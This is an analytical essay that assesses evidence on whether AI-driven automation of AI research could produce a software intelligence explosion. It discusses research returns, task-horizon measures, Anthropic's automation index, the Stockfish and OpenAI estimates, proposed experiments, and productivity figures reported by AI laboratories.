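Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the success curve can't show whether this is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce exactly the same curve. If such a mixture is the explanation, length is only a loose guide to difficulty, and some short tasks will still need humans after AI can do many long ones.

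The capability returns are lower if AI's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose the failure rate on short tasks varies as (length/h)^b, where h is the horizon. As h grows, failures on short tasks shrink as h^(−b), and the work in tasks beyond the horizon shrinks as h^(−k). The slower-shrinking term eventually dominates, so the smaller of b and k should replace k. Zhao cites fits to METR's data that put b at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, which reduces the capability returns to between 1.6 and 2.4, still enough to pass.

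They might not pass on a broader set of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 tasks from across the American labour market, all at least partly text-based. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than on METR's tasks, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

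If k were 1.31 and AI had a sharp cutoff in task length, horizon growth that fast would shrink the human-only share by 98% a year. The failure rate fell by only 22% to 27% a year. Using the failure rate as the human-only share gives capability returns of 0.7 to 0.9, even if all the improvement is attributed to software. Most of these tasks have little to do with AI research, and an output that needs editing can still save a researcher time. But the result shows that a rapidly growing horizon implies little about automation when success hardly depends on task length.

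#### A direct count at one company

Anthropic now tries to measure how much of its own research is automated. Its index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which includes work where AI does large portions under close human direction, and none was at AL5. A forecaster could therefore put the human-only share at less than 10%, 74% or 100%, depending on whether they count AI as able to do all work at AL3 or above, only the work Claude led, or only work at AL5.

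METR's tasks imply that AI can do a much larger share of the work than the 26% Claude leads. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the timed hours in METR's set, so a horizon of 16 hours and a k of 1.31 leave only 12% of the work to humans. But Tadepalli's condition depends on how fast the human-only share changes, not on its level. If we count everything Claude doesn't lead as human-only, that share fell from over 99% to 74% in six months, a rate of about 0.6 a year. With 46% of the credit going to software, the capability returns are about 0.8.

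A count from six months at one company is weak evidence, and the rate could rise as AI moves past early adoption. Still, both the count and the labour-market survey suggest that capability could be the tighter constraint.

### Six uncertain inputs and 200,000 draws

Tadepalli concludes the opposite from a simulation that draws all six inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates. The inputs are the software share, k, σ, and the growth rates of efficiency, research input and horizons.

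| | Central estimate | Range containing 95% of draws | Draws above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Only efficiency falls short in 37% of draws, compared with 7% where only capability does and 7% where both do. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, which Tadepalli considers a more robust finding than the 49%. But the simulation always converts horizons into automated work using a sharp cutoff and a Pareto tail, so its results don't account for the chance that this conversion is wrong.

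The central estimate of the capability returns is well above the simulation's median of 2.0. The ranges for k and σ extend much further below Tadepalli's preferred values than above them, so a typical draw is less favourable than the headline figure.

The 49% is the share of draws that pass when the inputs come from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli warns that such noisy historical data can't support a precise probability even if the model is right. The efficiency returns are so close to 1 that small choices can change the result a lot. For example, dropping the outlier from the four efficiency estimates would raise the share of draws that pass the efficiency condition from 56% to about 70%.

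#### Which measurement would help most

Tadepalli also calculates how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, if researchers learned one input exactly. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45%, learning research input would remove 11%, and learning any one of the other four would remove 2% or less. Learning the other five inputs together, without efficiency growth, would remove 24%. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

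The capability inputs score low because the capability returns usually pass whatever their exact values are. If horizons overstate automation, those returns would often be close to 1, and measuring them would become much more valuable. The simulation may also understate the importance of efficiency, because it averages the uncertainty that each efficiency source reports and ignores how much the sources disagree. As a result, 95% of its draws for efficiency growth lie between 0.42 and 2.02, which excludes the outlier of 0.09.

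#### Chips that only run researchers

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out compute for experiments, though *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* finds that experiments could be a severe bottleneck. Suppose experiments had Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 in research input, and compute for them had been growing 3.7-fold a year, a rate Tadepalli considers for an alternative calculation. The efficiency returns would then fall from 1.07 to about 0.53, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

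Tadepalli's equations also omit training. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between training the next model and running the current one, and a more capable model arrives only when its training ends. In the equations, AI can do new tasks as soon as the software level rises, without taking chips from the AI researchers already at work.

Another omission makes an explosion look less likely than it should. AI might become much better than any human at choosing research directions. In the model, this counts as a gain in efficiency, but the four efficiency estimates wouldn't include it because they mostly measure how much compute AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

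## What do the estimates say so far?

Most published estimates of the returns to software research (r) fall between 0.8 and 2, and most of their uncertainty ranges include 1. The estimates also differ in what they count as software and research, so an r of 1.4 can measure different things in different papers.

The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how much each update improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains from 2013 to 2024 into computing time, counting software as doubled when a new version needs half the time to play as well as the old one. They measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran. Epoch AI reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate a little more than one standard error below the threshold.

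For four other fields, the researchers had only one number for progress, its average rate over several years. The fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints), and SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The researchers compared each rate with growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject. They used a Bayesian method, starting with a broad guess about r and adjusting it to fit the data. A single data point can't adjust the guess much or show whether the law of motion fits the field at all.

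In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise with counts of papers and extended it to language models. They also tried a different approach that uses data on OpenAI's staff and compute.

| Source | Field and period | Software measure; research measure | Method | Estimate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess, 2013–2024 | Computing time; tests run | Fit to a time series | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
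| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute; authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Training data; authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.6 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Efficiency; authors | Bayesian, one data point | 3.5 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Efficiency; authors | Bayesian, one data point | 1.1 | Not significantly above 1 |
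| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training compute; papers | Bayesian, one data point | 1.89 | 90% range above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training compute; papers | Bayesian, one data point | 1.26 | Wide |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Training compute; staff and compute | Ratio of growth rates | 0.96 | None given |
| Forethought | AI software in general | Several measures; mostly researchers | Judgement | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 on fixed hardware |
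| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | AI software around 2030 | Equivalent copies; researchers | Computer vision figure, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Frontier laboratories since late 2022 | Efficiency; staff | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess because chess has the best data. That is statistically reasonable, but chess engines are very different from language models. The number of tests is also an odd measure of research input, since each test needs a person to propose a change and a machine to try it. An r of 0.83 therefore applies when the numbers of people and machines grow together.

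Estimates from outside software vary even more. Epoch AI quotes an r of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and its own replication gives 0.25. Forethought quotes about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Some of that gap must come from the choice of measure, because an r for productivity and an r for calculations per dollar are in different units.

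The Forethought range of 1 to 4 starts from the computer vision estimate and allows for gains that estimate leaves out. Better fine-tuning, tools and thinking speed might raise r by up to a factor of two, and gains in capability might raise it by up to another factor of two. Eth and Davidson then halve the range because the number of chips would be fixed. They also tried a calculation for algorithms of every kind. The median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. They advise being especially cautious about this result, which seems right, as most programmers don't invent algorithms.

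### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts from a value of 1.4 and arrives at a median of 1.2. Davidson and his co-author, Thomas Houlden, made five large adjustments, and the two values are close only because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

| Reason for the adjustment | Size | Running estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision record | | 1.4 |
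| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Hardware stays at one scale | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The starting estimate assumes that research on language models responds to effort as research on image recognition did. The uncertainty in that estimate alone is enough to leave the conclusion uncertain. If we start from 0.8 or 2.4, the ends of the 90% range, and apply the same proportional adjustments, the final estimate is about 0.7 or 2.1.

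Without the doubling for capability, which is based on the thin evidence described earlier, the final figure would be 0.6. Replacing the factor of 2 with 1.7, the figure from the machine-learning experiments, gives 1.02.

The factor of 1.45 is also necessary, since the chain ends at 0.83 without it. Davidson and Houlden give reasons for some increase, such as the role of these techniques in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but they also caution that improvements to a fixed underlying model may soon run out. None of this implies a factor of 1.45 specifically. The step also assumes that research on these techniques grew no faster than research on training. If it grew much faster, as one might expect in a new area, the extra progress took more extra effort and is weaker evidence about returns.

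The deduction for compute looks small. The paper gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so a reduction of only a quarter implies that the relevant compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden use this small deduction because the number of near-frontier experiments, which they consider the most important, has hardly grown. If experimental compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the deduction would be one half and the chain would end at 0.8.

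The 9/16 adjustment for fixed hardware and the final subtraction each lower the estimate a great deal but leave it above 1, although the result of the subtraction depends on the date. If software improves tenfold every two years, as the paper projects, the estimate drops below 1 in about 2032. If AI takes over the research in 2027 instead of 2030, the estimate is still about 1.45.

The conclusion therefore depends on both upward adjustments being about as large as the paper says, and on the compute deduction being no larger than it says. To allow for error, Davidson and Houlden give the final figure a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1. Their statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate at first is this percentage rounded, so it adds no evidence beyond the median and width they chose.

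### What the records can't separate

Ho and Whitfill think the data behind all these estimates are poor. They have only an average growth rate for output, so they must assume that software improved steadily. Reasoning models may have sped up that improvement, in which case the simple ratio of growth rates understates r.

Research input is even harder to measure. A count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic work that its researchers read. Adding academia would probably raise r, because academic labour and compute have grown more slowly than those of the laboratories. If software grows 3-fold a year and staff grows 2.3-fold, the ratio of growth rates is 1.3, but if a broader count of researchers grows 1.6-fold, the ratio is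 2.3. But many academic ideas may not work at the scale of frontier models, in which case the broader count includes a lot of irrelevant effort.

Erdil and colleagues describe the same choice in chess, where one could count people working on the best engines or everyone writing game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. They would like to use whichever measure of effort best explains progress. In practice, they find that often no measure does significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (a λ of zero), which makes λ/β hard to estimate.

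The economists who developed this method for whole industries had similar trouble. According to Erdil and colleagues, those economists considered using the falling price of light but dropped the idea because they didn't know how to count the research behind it. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower the price.

The problem with the estimates that matters most for a software intelligence explosion is that laboratories added staff and compute at the same time. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, software efficiency grew by 1.1 a year in natural logarithms, staff by 0.85 and spending on compute by 1.3. These rates are consistent with any division of the credit for the efficiency gains between staff and compute.

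| Compute weight (p) | r | Takeoff ratio if η = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

r hardly moves, since staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. The takeoff ratio falls by three quarters, because it depends on what would have happened if the chips had stopped growing, and they never did. It is above 1 only for a compute weight below about 0.16.

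Ho and Whitfill prefer a weight of about two thirds. In 2024, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. A weight of two thirds cuts every estimate of r by a factor of three, and even the 1.89 for language models drops to 0.63. (That assumes papers grew as fast as people and chips combined. If they grew more slowly, the cut should be larger.)

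This is the strongest numerical case against an explosion, but it counts a doubling of training efficiency as only one doubling of labour. With the conversion exponent (η) of 1.4 derived earlier, 0.63 becomes 0.88 and OpenAI's 0.32 becomes 0.45. OpenAI's figure would reach the threshold only if η were at least about 3.1, which is higher than anyone cited here has proposed.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt the model. Economists designed the law of motion for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research input by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation allows an enormous number of researchers to make enormous progress in five minutes. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that avoids this absurd result by making the current level of software limit how much progress additional researchers can add,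 but Ho and Whitfill say it is harder to estimate.

### Experiments that could separate them

More analysis of the same records won't help much, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. One would measure how much software progress comes from better data by training old and new algorithms on old and new datasets and comparing all four combinations. If most of the gain came from the datasets, they would think an explosion less likely, because better algorithms would have contributed less than the record suggests. That result would not settle the question, since AI might produce the data too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering training data is probably a one-off gain, whereas AI systems could help build the exercises that models practise on after their initial training.

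Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. If a team with a tenth of the compute gets 2.5 times less done, as Greenblatt guessed, the compute weight is 0.4. If it gets 4.6 times less done, the weight is two thirds. These results differ enough that a modest trial might distinguish them.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) is harder to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reports opposite results from two versions of its analysis, and small experiments wouldn't be much more conclusive. With a compute weight of 0.4, doubling a team's researchers raises its research input 1.52-fold if σ is 1 and 1.43-fold if σ is 0.5, and a trial would need very many teams to detect the difference. With ten times as many researchers, the increases are 4.0-fold and 2.2-fold. That difference is much easier to detect, but no laboratory is likely to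 hire ten times as many people for a study.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest running such an experiment with AI labour instead of human labour, which would make a tenfold increase affordable. The cheapest option they mention is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The managers' answers would be opinions, which are too imprecise to distinguish 1.52 from 1.43.

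The other proposed experiment would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs also work in large ones. Fixed chips are less of an obstacle if they usually do, but the pessimists about compute are right if the improvements tend to disappear in larger models. Checking this at the frontier requires frontier-sized training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Partly for this reason, Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate.

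These trials would show how research responds to people and chips at a single point in time. They would not measure r directly, because r also depends on the difficulty exponent (β), which can be observed only as the software improves. Forecasters would still need the historical growth rates, but they would no longer have to guess p when converting r into a takeoff ratio.

### Fifteen per cent per point

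Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by calculating how much AI must raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They find that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise it by 15%.

The calculation multiplies three numbers. For r, it uses a growth rate of 3-fold a year for software efficiency. It assumes that research input also grew 3-fold a year, since laboratory staff and the world's stock of AI chips both grew at roughly that rate. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore 1.

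To connect software to the index, they compare models trained with different amounts of compute. Multiplying compute by 2.7 (one unit in natural logarithms) is associated with a rise of about 6.5 points, so doubling it is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points. They assume that better software raises the index in the same way as more compute.

The remaining number is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point, which they can't observe. The condition is

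1 × rise per point × 6.5 > 1

and the rise must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. One point corresponds to software that is about 15% better, and with an r of 1, making software 15% better takes 15% more research. Each point has to supply the extra research that the next one needs. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

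For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity since coding agents appeared. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them 4 times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at about 9% a point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

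A rise of 9% a point gives a takeoff ratio of about 0.56. That is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. They think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that are limited by chips. With a labour weight of 0.6, the same fourfold gain would raise research effort by only about 5% a point.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was growing. Suppose the gain was 1.5-fold after the first ten points and rose to fourfold over the last six. The average would be the same, but each of the last six points would be worth about 18%, which passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

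The 15% depends heavily on the growth rate of software. The table uses other listed estimates of that rate, with research input still growing 3-fold a year.

| Software growth per year | r | Rise needed per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

If software is improving 10-fold a year, 9% a point is enough. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate one study finds for initial training at frontier scale, it is only half of what is needed. As long as estimates of software growth differ this much, even a careful measurement of how much AI helps researchers would not settle whether the condition is met.

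#### A second route to the same number

Cunningham and colleagues mention another way to estimate what a point is worth. Work on trading extra training for extra computation at the time of use implies that one point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. This gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to running them. For a point to be worth 15%, that share would have to be about half if the 30% figure is right, and the whole budget if the 15% figure is right.

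No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. If it were 10%, a point would be worth 1.5% to 3%, far less than the engineers' answers suggest.

The same figures give an independent estimate of the conversion exponent, η. Multiplying 15% to 30% per point by 6.5 points gives an η between about 1 and 2, the range that Greenblatt and Davidson reached by other means. This support is rough because the figure combines two older studies that used different tasks and model generations. If η is 2, r is 1 and experiments keep half of the budget, full automation brings the takeoff ratio to almost exactly 1.

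### What laboratories report

The laboratories have published several signs of faster research, which Cunningham and colleagues collect.

| Report | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | About 4× | Workers' own estimate of their productivity |
| METR's survey of technical workers, May 2026 | 1.4× to 2× | Workers' own estimate of their productivity |
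| Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8× | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 64%, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | How often Claude beat people at research decisions |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | 100× | Share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding |

OpenAI's figure describes a research input. A share can't exceed 100%, so one that grew 100-fold must have started at or below 1%. The figure shows that OpenAI finds AI labour worth paying for. Research input may therefore now be growing much faster than 3-fold a year, which would lower r unless software growth has sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues leave the figure out of their estimate of r because their software growth rate comes from a 2024 study.

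Lines of code are a poor measure of progress too, since AI can write ten lines where a person would write three. The research decisions are more relevant, because many people expect choosing the next experiment to be hard for AI. But we can't tell how much sooner the research gets done from the fact that AI made the better choice 64% of the time.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This could be true even if the fourfold productivity gain in its survey of engineers is correct, because the law of motion predicts that the pace of progress rises much less than labour productivity. If labour becomes four times as productive, research input rises 1.6-fold when labour has a weight of one third and 2.3-fold when it has a weight of 0.6. If λ is 0.6, the pace of progress then rises only 1.3-fold or 1.65-fold. If the true productivity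 gain is nearer to the 1.4-fold to 2-fold in METR's survey, the pace would have risen by 7% to 28%, which would be hard to detect.

Anthropic's finding is better evidence than the survey about the current pace, because it concerns progress rather than how productive people feel. It counts against the more dramatic readings of the 8-fold and 100-fold figures, but it can't show whether the feedback loop would sustain itself if AI did most of the research.

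### Why one speed-up doesn't reveal r

A speed-up measured at one moment depends on how much research input has risen and on λ. The returns also depend on β, whose effect appears only later.

Suppose AI doubles a laboratory's research input overnight and the input then stays at its new level. If λ is 0.6, software immediately improves 1.52 times as fast, whatever β is. But r depends on β, so it is 1.5 if β is 0.4 and 0.75 if β is 0.8. Measuring the pace the next day would not distinguish these two cases.

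The difference comes from how long the boost lasts. Suppose software was improving 3.5-fold a year before the change. When r is 1.5, growth takes about eight months to fall back to its old rate, and by then the software is 2.8 times better. When r is 0.75, it takes about four months, and the software is 1.7 times better. An evaluator would need to follow the pace for most of a year and also know how research input had changed. That is difficult when the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and every new model changes how much the AI contributes.

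Likewise, the absence of a speed-up doesn't show that r is low. AI would barely speed up research at a laboratory with an r of 1.5 while it did only a small part of the work. If a laboratory with an r of 0.75 deployed a large AI workforce for the first time, its pace of research could triple before the gain faded.
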